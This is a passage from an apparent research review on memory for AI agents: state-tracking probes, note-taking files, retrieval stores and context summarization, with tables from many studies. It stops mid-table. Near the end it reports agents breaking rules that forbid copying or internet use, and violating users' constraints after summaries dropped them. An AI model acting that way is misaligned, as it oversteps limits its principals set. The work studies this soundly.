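These results also provide a small test of decoupling, if we treat written steps as an aid. With written steps, 12 of the 18 models got all 60 items right, though their core scores ranged from 0 to 56. Within this group, the core score did not predict performance with the aid. But the task was short, with only seven updates, and perfect scores can hide differences, as they did for the two agents in the first section on ten steps. Hou and colleagues did not request written steps on the longer lists, where differences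 might have reappeared.

### Comparing the probe with a leaderboard

Hou and colleagues also compared their results with an outside measure, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. It scores models on function calling, which means choosing a piece of software to run and giving it the right inputs. Some tasks take many steps, and the model has to keep track of a state that its own calls change. Hou and colleagues used the published scores from December 2025 instead of rerunning the tasks.

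They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares the models two at a time. Tau is the share of pairs that are in the same order on both tests minus the share that are in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. Eighteen models make 153 pairs. Without ties, a tau of 0.45 would mean the same order for about 73% of the pairs, and 0.72 for about 86%.

The table gives tau for four of the tests, with 95% intervals in parentheses. In the cancellation test, every update is followed by one that undoes it.

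| Test of the bare model | Overall score | Multi-Turn score | Agentic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core items, little room for steps | 0.45 (0.04 to 0.84) | 0.42 (0.02 to 0.79) | 0.45 (0.07 to 0.80) |
| Core items with written steps | 0.63 (0.43 to 0.78) | 0.63 (0.43 to 0.77) | 0.72 (0.48 to 0.87) |
| Single-step arithmetic | 0.72 (0.53 to 0.86) | 0.74 (0.57 to 0.87) | 0.69 (0.48 to 0.85) |
| Cancellation | 0.27 (−0.14 to 0.68) | 0.29 (−0.12 to 0.70) | 0.30 (−0.13 to 0.72) |

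The estimates are too uncertain to show that plain arithmetic predicts tool use best or that the core test, which was designed to measure state tracking, is a distant third. To get the intervals, Hou and colleagues 10,000 times drew 18 models at random from their 18, allowing repeats, and recalculated tau. The results varied widely because, with so few models, tau depends heavily on which ones are included. The true link between the core test and the Overall score could be close to zero or stronger than any estimate in the table.

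Two predictors can differ in quality even when their intervals overlap. Since every test used the same models, a better comparison is the difference between two correlations within each random draw. For the Overall score, the core test's tau was 0.27 lower than that of arithmetic, but the interval for this difference ran from 0.66 lower to 0.09 higher. The differences for the Multi-Turn and Agentic scores were just as uncertain, as were those between the core items with and without written steps. Arithmetic was a clearly better predictor than the core test in three of the leaderboard's 15 subcategories, but this is weak evidence given so many comparisons and no correction for their number.

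The order also depends on a few models. If we leave out the three made by Anthropic, the core test goes from 0.27 behind to 0.01 ahead. Leaving out the four models whose core answers mostly hit the token limit has a similar effect. So arithmetic may appear superior largely because those answers hit the limit.

The two tests with the highest correlations, around 0.7, don't help in choosing between the leading models. Twelve models tie for first place with written steps and eight tie for first place in arithmetic, so the correlations have to come from the lower-scoring models. With written steps, most of the variation is between the three smallest models, which got 19 to 21 items right, and the others, which got at least 54.

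It is also doubtful that state tracking explains these correlations. In this sample, performance on a single addition, which requires no tracking, correlates with leaderboard success at least as strongly as performance on the core test does. The simplest explanation is that stronger models tend to be better at most things. Hou and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few general dimensions of ability predicted models' aggregate scores on agent benchmarks.

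Hou and colleagues relate bare-model tests to one set of leaderboard scores, with no unaided scores for comparison, so they can't show whether access to tools made the tests more or less predictive. This is the main difficulty in using their results to assess decoupling. The positive correlations do count against the strongest version of decoupling, in which tests of the bare model don't predict at all how a model performs with tools. Hou and colleagues recommend the probe for finding where a model's answers get worse, and advise against using it in place of a test of tool use.

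### Other tests of memory in language models

Researchers have built several other sets of memory tests for language models, but have seldom compared the results with performance on agent tasks. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, because it compares test results with performance in conversational games. The games include Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using forbidden words, and Private/Shared, in which the model plays a customer giving information to a service agent and has to say after each turn what the agent already knows.

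Momentè and colleagues tested eight open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Their working memory test was 3-back, in which the model sees a series of letters and decides whether each one matches the letter three places earlier. 3-back scores correlated significantly with performance in the games but not with scores on two standard question-answering benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. This makes sense because what a player knows changes over the several turns of a game, while a benchmark question is presented all at once.

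The contrast is fragile, though. The correlation with Private/Shared was 0.62, which is statistically significant, and the correlation with MMLU was 0.50, which is not. But eight models make only 28 pairs, and reversing the order of one or two would have made the correlations about the same. A general test of following instructions also correlated with the games, at 0.62 to 0.76, which again suggests that overall strength explains much of the pattern. The models also answered without written steps throughout, so the results apply to models in conversation rather than models with notes.

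"Working memory" may also be too broad a name for what these tests measure. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave six open models from 2024 a series of classic psychology tests. The models could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, whereas people manage about seven. The models also beat typical human scores on operation span. But their accuracy at repeating 15 digits backwards, which is beyond most people, ranged from 0% to 83%.

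The models did far worse on tests of control. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the participant sorts cards by number, shape or color and is told only whether each choice was right. The correct rule changes from time to time without warning. Healthy adults sort about 77% of the cards correctly. With instructions like those given to people, the models sorted 12% to 32% correctly, no better than picking a rule at random each time. Even with a strategy spelled out in the prompt, the best model reached 52%. In another test, the models had to respond to the middle letter of a string and ignore the letters around it. When the surrounding letters called for a different response, the models were right only 40% to 60% of the time, compared with well over 90% for people.

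People with greater working memory capacity tend to be better at these kinds of control, but De Langis and colleagues found no such link in the models. A high score on a span test would therefore be a poor reason to trust a model with a task whose rules change halfway through.

Written reasoning helped with only some of this. On the strings with conflicting letters, a reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B raised accuracy from 47% to 91%. On card sorting it did no better than the ordinary version, and its reasoning often contained invented details or ignored the strategy in the prompt. Writing things down was enough for a problem that the model sees all at once, but not for one where it had to keep revising its view in response to feedback, which is closer to what most agents do. Today's strongest models would probably do better on all of these tests. De Langis and colleagues did not measure any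 agent's performance, so it is a guess that their control tests would predict it better than their span tests.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, also report results only for the bare model, but their task closely resembles a file of notes. The model reads a stream of updates in which each new value replaces an old one, like a patient's blood pressure rising from 120 to 128 and then falling to 125. At the end, it must give the latest value of every item. Wang and Sun used 46 items and updated each between 3 and 400 times, mixing the updates at random. The task requires no arithmetic, and the prompt states clearly that only the last value counts.

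Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of updates doubled. The larger models still did fairly well at 400 updates per item, while nearly all the medium-sized ones had dropped to zero. Most of the wrong answers were old values of the right item, which is what psychologists call interference. Accuracy also fell when Wang and Sun kept text length constant, so length alone didn't explain the drop. Models with more parameters were less prone to interference, but context window size made no significant difference. Telling the models to forget the earlier values barely helped.

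Hou and colleagues' probe has similar items, in which an object gets a new color, location or status. The models answered about 90% of those correctly, but with only three objects and at most seven updates. The two results are compatible if interference is harmless at first and builds up slowly. A short diagnostic would then miss it, and it would affect an agent only after many hours of work.

The order of the updates also mattered. When all the updates to one item came together, the models stayed nearly perfect up to a certain number of updates, which varied by model, and then failed abruptly. If an agent in the coding example adds a new line to its notes after every edit, the notes become a stream like Wang and Sun's, with the current state of the invoices after a series of outdated ones. Grouping the lines by the file they describe should help until one file has too many updates. Replacing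 the old line avoids the problem, if the agent replaces the right line and writes the new one correctly.

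## Experiments with note-taking files and retrieval memory

The most direct way to find out what a memory store does for an agent is to run the agent on the same model with and without the store. Testing for decoupling requires several models, and most of these experiments use only two to four. They also tend to start from an agent in a simple scaffold, not from the bare model, so they can't validate any particular diagnostic. But if adding a store doesn't change how the models rank, a test that predicted their ranking without the store should still predict it.

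### Finding one page among many

*The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) calculates how many reads an agent needs to find one item in a store. A page is as much text as fits in the context window, so the agent reads one page at a time. If nothing outside a page indicates what is on it, the agent has to open pages until it finds the item. With N pages, this takes N reads in the worst case and (N + 1)/2 on average.

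Now suppose the store has an index. Each index page divides the remaining pages into b groups and lists the range of entries in each, so reading it narrows the search by a factor of b. In a store of N pages, the agent then needs at most log_b N reads, rounded up, plus one for the page itself. If the store has a million pages and each index page lists 100 groups, the agent needs four reads with the index and about half a million on average without it. If the agent adds a page and looks something up at every step, the total number of reads over T steps is proportional to T² without an index and to T log T with one.

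The proof assumes that the agent follows the index correctly, and Mainen tested whether models do. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, had to find the value filed under a given number in a store with ten items on each page. The values were random letters, so the model couldn't know them in advance.

With 500 items in random order, GPT-4o-mini opened a median of 21 pages. Sorting the items should have helped a lot, because an agent can open the middle page, see whether the target comes before or after it, and rule out half of the store each time. That takes about six reads for 50 pages. GPT-5.4 needed five, but GPT-4o-mini still needed 21, because it lost track of the range it had narrowed the search to and went back to pages it had already read. With an index, both models needed one. (This leaves out the call that fetches the index, so for GPT-5.4 the fairer comparison is probably five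 calls with two.)

Repeatedly halving a range is a small state-tracking task, since the model has to keep the current upper and lower limits right. A state-tracking diagnostic could plausibly have predicted which model would search the sorted pages efficiently, but the index removed the difference in efficiency. This is decoupling on a small scale, for two models and one measure. The index improved accuracy less. GPT-5.4 was always right, while GPT-4o-mini made a few mistakes with or without the index. With 2,000 items and a two-level index, GPT-4o-mini was right only 76% of the time. Mainen attributes these errors to copying the wrong value from the right page.

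The index also introduced a new kind of failure. Mainen replaced the random letters with one-sentence encyclopedia facts, filed alphabetically, and again used a two-level index, in which the agent first chooses a section and then a page. With 200 facts, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 27%. In 22 of the 30 trials it used up its limit of 100,000 tokens, and in most trials it never opened a page of facts. With random letters or plain numbers in a store of the same size, its accuracy was at least 95%. Mainen attributes the failure to the model recognizing the topics and answering from its training instead of looking the facts up.

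Familiar content alone can't explain the failure, which also seems to have required an extra step of navigation. With a one-level index over the same 200 facts, GPT-4o-mini was right every time. Each section held 100 items, so the collapse also came when the model first had more than one section to choose from.

So with the index, the model no longer had to keep track of a search, but it did have to follow a lookup procedure even when it could give a plausible answer without one. This resembles the third claim from the first section, that a tool makes a different ability matter. But Mainen did not test GPT-5.4, the stronger model, on the encyclopedia facts, so we don't know whether it would have avoided the weaker model's problem. Mainen recommends letting language models build indexes, where understanding the content helps, and letting ordinary software follow them.

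### Notes on top of a full history

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested many more models and had a discouraging result for note-taking. It ran ten open models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, which would take a person from less than five minutes to more than two hours each. Each model attempted each task three times in an ordinary loop and three times with a scratchpad, for a total of 23,392 completed attempts. In the scratchpad version, the agent had a tool for adding notes, and the scaffold pasted all the notes into every later prompt.

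The table shows average scores on tasks that would take a person more than half an hour. A score of 1 means the agent completed every part of a task.

| Model | Without scratchpad | With scratchpad | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.90 | 0.87 | −0.03 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.85 | 0.71 | −0.14 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 0.76 | 0.73 | −0.03 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.71 | 0.58 | −0.13 |
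| Qwen3 32B | 0.59 | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.58 | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.36 | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.26 | 0.20 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.07 | −0.02 |

No model improved. Khanal and colleagues label the effect "hurts" for six models and "neutral" for the other four, but they apply the labels inconsistently. A change within 0.03 is supposed to be neutral, yet they label a drop of 0.03 as neutral for DeepSeek V3 and as harmful for GLM-4.5 Air and Llama 3.3 70B. Rounding may explain the difference, but the count of six includes those last two models, and only the other four clearly lost more than 0.03.

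Khanal and colleagues recommend against adding this kind of memory to agents on long tasks without careful calibration. Their design supports a narrower conclusion, because the scaffold kept sending the full history as well. The notes repeated things the model could already see, so the agents may have offloaded very little. Each note also used up a step, out of a limit that the paper gives as both 50 and 70, and every later prompt that included the note used up more of the 120,000 input tokens allowed per attempt. An agent that took careful notes could therefore run out of steps or tokens sooner than one that took none. Khanal and colleagues themselves blame this overhead. The token limit also kept the history from growing very long, and notes should help most when the history is very long.

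In the study, a model's score in the ordinary loop closely predicted its score with the scratchpad. Across the ten models, the correlation between the two scores is 0.98, and only three pairs of neighboring models change places in the ranking. This would make sense if the scratchpad left the original task in place and added another one.

### Taking the history away

An experiment has to remove something from the prompt to test offloading properly. *Memory in the Loop* (Khan and Lipizzi, 2026) does this by showing the model only the last four messages of a conversation. A user planning a trip mentions five lasting constraints, such as being vegetarian, and a few turns later, when the model can no longer see them, asks it to list them. The table gives the average number of constraints each of four models listed correctly over five runs.

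| Model | No aid | Repeats the constraints in every reply | Store | Store that rejects duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | 0 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| gpt-5 | 0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| gpt-5.5 | 0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The models scored zero without an aid because the design put the facts out of reach, so the zeros aren't evidence about the models themselves. Telling the models that earlier messages would disappear made no difference. Because the scores without an aid are all the same, they can't predict anything. The experiment can therefore show that a store helps, but not whether it makes performance independent of ability.

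The experiment shows why agents with a store still fail. The store kept all 244 notes the models wrote, but the models saved the same constraint up to four times in different words because they could no longer see that they had already saved it. They also saved incidental details. At the end they searched the store once, and the search returned at most eight entries. Duplicates took up some of those places and pushed out other stored constraints. Every run with ten or fewer entries was perfect, and all the misses came from runs with 11 to 17 entries.

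Khan and Lipizzi then had the software compare each new note with the existing ones and silently discard it if it was too similar. This made 18 of the 20 runs perfect. In one of the other two, the model never tried to save one of the constraints, and software can't easily supply a note that the model never wrote. When they later repeated the whole experiment, gpt-5-nano did worse because in some runs it saved the facts but never looked them up.

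Repeating every constraint in every reply worked perfectly without a store. This costs little with five facts, but more as the conversation gets longer. In a 25-turn version, repetition cost 23% to 58% more than using no aid, depending on the model, while the store that rejected duplicates cost at most 26% more. Khan develops the store used in these tests, which is a reason for some caution about the comparison.

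In a second experiment, the software, rather than the model, controlled when to look something up. An agent had to sort through 24 security alerts, half of which repeated earlier alerts in different words. From the part of the conversation they could see, gpt-5-nano and gpt-5-mini recognized only about five of the 12 repeats. When the software checked the store before every investigation, neither model investigated any alert twice. Khan and Lipizzi then slowed the store so much that every check timed out, and both models repeated an average of 7.2 investigations. When they instead pasted the store's contents into the prompt at the start of each turn, gpt-5-nano averaged 0.6 repeats and gpt-5-mini 0.4. The automatic check worked very well, but the two models did equally badly without it, so the results don't show whether it would let a weak model match a strong one.

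In *AgenticSTS*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also removed the history, but in a much longer task. Their agent plays Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which a run involves hundreds of decisions. For each decision, the scaffold builds a new prompt from fixed instructions, the current state of the game and the relevant rules. It can add summaries of past games and strategy guides that apply to the situation. Because the scaffold selects the guides, the model doesn't have to search for them.

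Gemini 3.1 Pro won three games out of ten without the stored summaries and guides, and six out of ten with them. If they made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 37% of the time. A version with the full prompt but neither summaries nor guides won four games, and a version with only the guides won six. So the guides may have helped, but ten games per version are too few to show this.

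Cheng and colleagues then gave the same store, built from Gemini's games, to two other models. The scores below are out of 100, with 100 for a win and partial credit for progress.

| Model | Games per version | Score without store | Score with store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 70.4 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 41.3 | 33.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5 | 14.6 | 26.9 |

The models stayed in the same order, but the gap between Qwen and DeepSeek shrank from about 27 points to 7. If DeepSeek's drop in score is real, it would fit Norman's point that a representation can suit one user better than another. But with five games each and no wins by either model, the drop could easily be chance.

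Two other publicly available agents, which resend the whole history with every decision, won none of their five games each with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their prompts grew to as many as 500,000 tokens, compared with about 5,000 for the main part of a typical AgenticSTS prompt. But they differ from AgenticSTS in many other ways, and one often failed by issuing invalid actions. Cheng and colleagues leave a proper comparison for later. The game is also an easy case for removing the history, because it supplies its exact current state at every decision. In the coding example, the agent has the state of the invoice file only if it inspects the file or keeps a good note.

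*Memex(RL)* (2026) describes a compromise between keeping the history and discarding it. The prompt contains a short summary with an index, and an archive outside the prompt holds the full evidence. The model can use the index to fetch the original of any detail. Nothing is lost, which avoids the limit on summaries from the section on mathematics, but the model has to choose which entry to fetch and when. These skills are hard to train because a well-chosen entry may not help until many steps later. *Memex(RL)* therefore adapts reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, to reward good use of the archive. It reports higher success on tasks with dozens to hundreds of steps when space in the prompt is limited.

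### Knowing when to stop searching

An agent that searches its store at the right time may still search badly. Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* by asking agents questions about past conversations. For each question, they kept the conversations containing the answer and added up to 400 irrelevant ones, lengthening the history from about 4,000 tokens to a million. They counted an attempt as a success if the agent answered correctly after at most two calls to its memory system.

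They tested three sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, with several memory systems. The table shows the results for three of these systems with all 400 irrelevant conversations included.

| Memory system | Result | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG | More than two calls (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Right within two calls (%) | 58.2 | 63.5 | 68.8 |
| LiCoMemory | More than two calls (%) | 38.6 | 15.7 | 2.0 |
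| | Right within two calls (%) | 52.2 | 78.5 | 80.1 |
| Mem0 | More than two calls (%) | 1.4 | 83.6 | 79.2 |
| | Right within two calls (%) | 13.0 | 7.0 | 16.8 |

With LiCoMemory, which lets the agent search repeatedly, the largest model nearly always stayed within the limit, while the smallest often exceeded it. The size of the store made little difference, and the 8B model exceeded the limit 37.2% of the time even when the store held no irrelevant conversations. In one example, it kept rephrasing its search, while the stronger model found enough evidence with a single search.

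No single ranking of these models would have predicted the results with all three systems, and the larger models were not always better at knowing when to stop. With Mem0, they kept searching, while the 8B model usually stopped early with a wrong answer. When the store held only relevant conversations, the 8B model was the most successful of the three within two calls, at 43.6%, and the 235B model the least, at 23.2%. HippoRAG returns its results in one search, so the models didn't have to decide when to stop, and the gap between the smallest and largest was only about 11 points, compared with 28 for LiCoMemory.

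Part of this depends on where Shao and colleagues set the limit. They didn't interrupt agents that went over it, so the agents had no reason to make fewer calls. If we ignore the limit and count every correct final answer, the 8B model did better with LiCoMemory (63.1%) than with HippoRAG (58.2%), but under the two-call limit it did worse with LiCoMemory.

A firmer scaffold could apparently solve the problem of stopping with little loss of accuracy. In an earlier set of LiCoMemory runs, a lower step limit kept the 8B model within two calls every time, and the model got 61.5% of the answers right, averaged over all history sizes. Shao and colleagues then raised the step limit and reran the attempts that had used exactly two calls. The 8B model now went over two calls in 37.7% of all attempts, but most of the extra searching was wasted, and its overall accuracy rose by less than two points.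 Under the lower limit, the 32B and 235B models got about 80% right, so the limit made up for the 8B model's trouble with stopping but still left it nearly 20 points behind.

### A second model to keep the notes

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, used a separate model to manage an agent's memory. They observe that agents often stop acting on information that is still in the context window. For example, an agent may read a requirement early on and then violate it while fixing an unrelated bug. Their memory agent reads the last eight messages after every step and updates a bank of facts and past attempts. It then either adds a short reminder to the main agent's next prompt or adds nothing.

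The experiments used two models as the main agent. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks, and τ²-Bench of customer service conversations with a simulated user.

| Benchmark | Main agent | Without memory agent (%) | With memory agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6 | 45.9 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5 | 45.9 |
| τ²-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0 | 61.8 |
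| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2 | 68.7 |

Sonnet, the weaker model, gained more on both benchmarks. It caught up with Opus on Terminal-Bench, where it had trailed by only five of 85 tasks, and its deficit on τ²-Bench fell from about 11 points to 7. This looks like partial decoupling, but the memory agent was Opus 4.6 in every case. Sonnet therefore had help from a stronger model, while Opus had help from a copy of itself, and that difference alone could have narrowed the gap.

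Further tests on τ²-Bench suggest that the stored notes were not the main reason for Sonnet's gains. The full system scored 61.2% here, slightly less than in the main results. It scored 60.8% without the bank, when Opus based its reminders only on the recent messages. The bank seems to have mattered more for the 50 airline tasks, where reminders without it lowered the score from 68% to 62% and the full system raised it to 78%. Showing Sonnet the entire bank at every step, instead of selected reminders, produced a lower overall score of 58.6%, so it evidently helped more to have Opus choose which note mattered. Always adding a reminder scored 61.5%, about the same as allowing Opus to add nothing.

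If the memory agent does the difficult part, its ability should matter, and some evidence suggests that it does. Wu and colleagues paired a larger Qwen model with a memory agent based on Qwen3.5-27B. Before training, the memory agent slightly lowered the average score on a set of terminal tasks, from 0.709 to 0.693. After training in when to give reminders, it raised the score to 0.734. On Terminal-Bench, which wasn't used in training, the trained version increased the success rate from 37.6% to 41.1%, or three more tasks. An agent with a separate memory component therefore still depends on model ability, but some of that dependence shifts to the model that keeps the notes.

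### Wrong and outdated entries

An agent also has to judge whether to trust what it finds. Mainen tested a damaged index, in which every range of entries pointed to the wrong page. With 500 random items, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 58%, compared with 94% when it had no index and the items were in random order. It followed the index to the wrong page and often failed to recover. On the encyclopedia facts, the same model made the opposite mistake and ignored a correct index. Telling a model to trust its store more, or less, would help with only one of these mistakes.

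Wu and colleagues describe a case where an airline customer claimed to have Gold status, but the airline's records showed an ordinary membership. Without the memory agent, the main agent paid compensation based on the customer's claim. The memory agent prevented this mistake by reminding the main agent to rely on verified records. But the memory agent also made errors, and sometimes presented a guess with too much confidence.

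Outdated notes are harder to spot than a damaged index, because they were once correct. Khan and Lipizzi's check for duplicates could produce them. It discards a new note that closely resembles an old one, and a correction usually resembles the note it corrects. In the coding example, the agent might first write that the invoice file is half converted and later that it is fully converted. If the software treated these notes as duplicates, it would keep the first and discard the second, while reporting to the model that both had been saved. This couldn't affect the trip-planning results, because none of the user's constraints changed.

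The other experiments also provide little evidence about outdated notes. Shao and colleagues deliberately kept the relevant evidence unchanged and excluded outdated or contradictory memories. Wu and colleagues' memory agent can delete old entries, but they don't measure how reliably it deletes the right ones. The nearest evidence is still Wang and Sun's test of bare models, which gave old values more and more often as the updates accumulated. Scores on that test may predict how well an agent manages a changing store. To check, researchers would have to give several models a store whose facts change during the task and compare their success with their scores on the bare-model test.

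## Experiments with context summarization

A summary replaces an agent's history, so on the next call the model can't check a bad summary against the original. A note-taking file only adds to the history, so if the agent in the coding example writes a bad note, the test output behind it may still be in the prompt. The same model usually writes the summary and then works from it, so a weakness in the model can affect the agent twice.

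### How a summary replaces the history

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The scaffold counts the tokens in use after each turn. When they reach a threshold, typically 90% to 95% of the context window, it prompts the model to summarize its work. The prompt in the paper's experiments calls for what the agent has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing, what comes next, important technical decisions, and any user requests or constraints that should persist. The scaffold then discards the history and starts a fresh context with the summary and an instruction to continue.

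Scaffolds differ in what they keep word for word. The scaffold in these experiments kept only the system prompt, the general instructions that come before any task, so the user's opening message survived only if the summary repeated it. Other scaffolds also keep the opening message and the last few turns. They would preserve the remark about the payment company, while the scaffold in these experiments could lose it.

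A long run may need many summaries. The model writes each new one from the previous summary and the turns since then, so a fact left out of one summary will be missing from all later ones unless the agent comes across it again.

### Hiding old outputs instead

A scaffold can also shorten the history without using a model. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) tested a method that replaces every tool output more than ten turns old with a short placeholder and keeps all of the agent's reasoning and commands. Tool outputs make up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, the scaffold they used, so this removes most of the old text, though the history still grows slowly. They also tested a summarizing version, which condensed 21 turns at a time and kept the opening message and the last ten turns word for word.

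They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, to compare both methods with an agent that kept its full history. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, and most figures have a margin of error of about four points.

| Model | Full history | Old outputs hidden | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-32B (thinking) | 23.0 | 24.6 | 24.8 |
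| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 40.4 | 36.4 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 | 54.8 | 53.8 |

Hiding old outputs did about as well as summarizing them in four of the five cases and five points better in the fifth. Both methods cut the cost by roughly half in most cases. The models ranked in the same order as they did with their full history when the scaffold hid old outputs, and with summaries only the two versions of Gemini switched places. So an agent's success with its full history predicted its success with either method quite well.

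Summaries also made some runs longer. Qwen3-Coder took 15% more turns with them than with the full history. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop.

The simpler method also needed some tuning. Hiding outputs after ten turns worked badly in a second scaffold, OpenHands, and the researchers had to raise the limit to 58. They think this is because OpenHands keeps failed attempts at a command in the record, while SWE-agent removes them.

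### Better memory or just a shorter prompt?

If an agent does better with summaries than with its full history, the summaries may have kept the right facts, or they may simply have removed clutter. A version with no history at all can help to tell these apart. *TIDE* (2026) uses such a version to calculate what it calls the Memory Index:

Memory Index = score with the full history − score with no history

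The model and environment stay the same. In the second condition, the agent sees only the task description and the latest observation. The score is the share of tasks solved so far, averaged over the steps of the run, so early successes count more.

In FrozenLake, a grid puzzle in which each observation shows the whole situation, the index was negative for several models, meaning that their own history made them worse. In WebShop, where an agent searches an online store and can't see everything at once, history generally helped. Most of the benefit came from the five most recent turns, which may be why hiding outputs after ten turns did so little harm on software tasks. In a setting like FrozenLake, a summary with nothing useful in it could still raise the score, because it would replace history that was hurting the model.

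*Measure Before You Manage* (2026) recommends four separate measurements for any memory system:

- stored state: what the system holds, and in what form
- delivered context: how much of it the model actually receives in each call
- management work: the extra model calls, computing and time the system uses
- outcome: whether the agent completes the task, along with measures of how it worked

Its experiments show how the first three can mislead. Five memory policies had the same token limit on eight coding tasks, but no two of them delivered similar amounts of context on all eight. One policy made 285 extra model calls to rate the importance of stored items, and another made 169 to write summaries. A better result under the same limit could therefore come from more context or more computation.

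The paper also warns that gains from tuning may not carry over to new tasks. On the 15 tasks used to develop it, one policy reduced repeated tool calls by an average of 1.6 per task compared with discarding the oldest items first. On eight new tasks the reduction was 0.5, which could easily be chance. Repeated calls are also a weak measure of outcome, because rerunning a test after an edit is often sensible.

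### Five ways to summarize

Salle and colleagues tested newer models on much longer tasks. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in the same scaffold, OpenCode. In PaperBench, the agent writes code to reproduce a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program that it can run but whose code it can't see. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours to train a small language model. Gemini rarely used enough context to need a summary, so its results are weak evidence about summarization.

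The first experiment varied the context length at which the scaffold summarized. For Opus and GPT-5.4, varying this threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens made no clear difference. GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 out of 1 on PaperBench with a threshold of 260,000 or more, level with the other models, but only 0.38 with a threshold of 160,000. At that lower threshold, it averaged 28 summaries per run across the benchmarks, compared with 15 for GPT-5.4 and five for Opus. The number of summaries alone doesn't explain the drop, because GPT-5.4 did no worse even in runs with 16 or more summaries.

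So a PaperBench test with few summaries would have missed a large difference between the models. The ability to cope with repeated summaries may matter only when a scaffold summarizes often. GPT-5.3-Codex is also older and has a smaller context window. Salle and colleagues can't tell whether it writes worse summaries or has had less training in continuing from them.

The second experiment kept the threshold at 160,000 tokens and varied the method. The table shows PaperBench scores, where "similar" means close to the model's score with the default summary.

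| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default: the model summarizes its own work | – | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Also hide old tool outputs | similar | similar | similar |
| Also save the full history to a file | similar | similar | 0.24 |
| Remove old reasoning before summarizing | similar | 0.43 | similar |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the summary | similar | 0.43 | 0.18 |

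No method clearly beat the default on any of the three benchmarks. Even saving the full history to a file didn't help, although the agent could then look up anything the summary had left out.

The last row is the most direct evidence on whether the model's limits come back through the summary. Both OpenAI models did much worse when Haiku, a smaller model, wrote their summaries, but Opus did not. Opus may be better able to use Haiku's summaries because both models come from Anthropic. These results cover only three papers with two runs each, so the sizes of the drops are uncertain.

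### Rules that exist only in the conversation

On ProgramBench, changing the method made no significant difference to any model's score. Salle and colleagues argue that benchmarks like this are an easy test of summaries because the goal never changes, no user interrupts, and the agent's work stays on disk. If a summary leaves out what the agent did, the agent can reread its files.

It can't recover a rule that way. The ProgramBench prompt forbids copying the original program, using the internet and basing the new program on the old one, but these rules appeared only in the opening message, which the scaffold discarded. The average summary by GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Opus, even though the summarization prompt asked for constraints. Averaged over the models, the first summary in a run left out 0.92 rules and the tenth left out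 1.93.

It is less clear that this led to cheating. In runs with no violations before the first summary, when a summary omitted a rule, agents broke that rule before the next summary in 0.6% of cases, compared with 0.3% when the summary kept it. There were only 26 violations in total, so the difference could be due to chance. Recording rules accurately is evidently a different skill from obeying them. Opus's summaries kept the rules best, but in 10 of its 12 runs with violations, it had already broken a rule before any summary.

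Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users gave instructions along the way. The summaries kept 81% of the 269 constraints. They lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, 36% of the instructions about how to work, and 37% of the limits on what to change. The remark about the payment company is a constraint of this last kind. When a constraint came up again later, agents violated 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 it had kept (19%). This difference could also be due to chance.

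A benchmark score may therefore be a poor measure of how safely an agent works for someone who gives instructions as they go. The agent can forget that it was supposed to leave one file alone and still finish the shop's price conversion and pass its tests.

### One agent, twelve summary writers

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how much depends on the model that writes the summary by changing that model and keeping the agent the same. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 or, for office work, GPT-5.5 Codex. The researchers chose 200 tasks in web search, coding and office work that the agent had solved in all three of its trial runs. They stopped one successful run of each task a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and had each of twelve models condense the history to about 10% of its length. The agent then continued from each summary three times, with no more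 actions than the original run had left.

The table shows the percentage of continuations that succeeded.

| Summary writer | Search | Coding | Office work | Overall |
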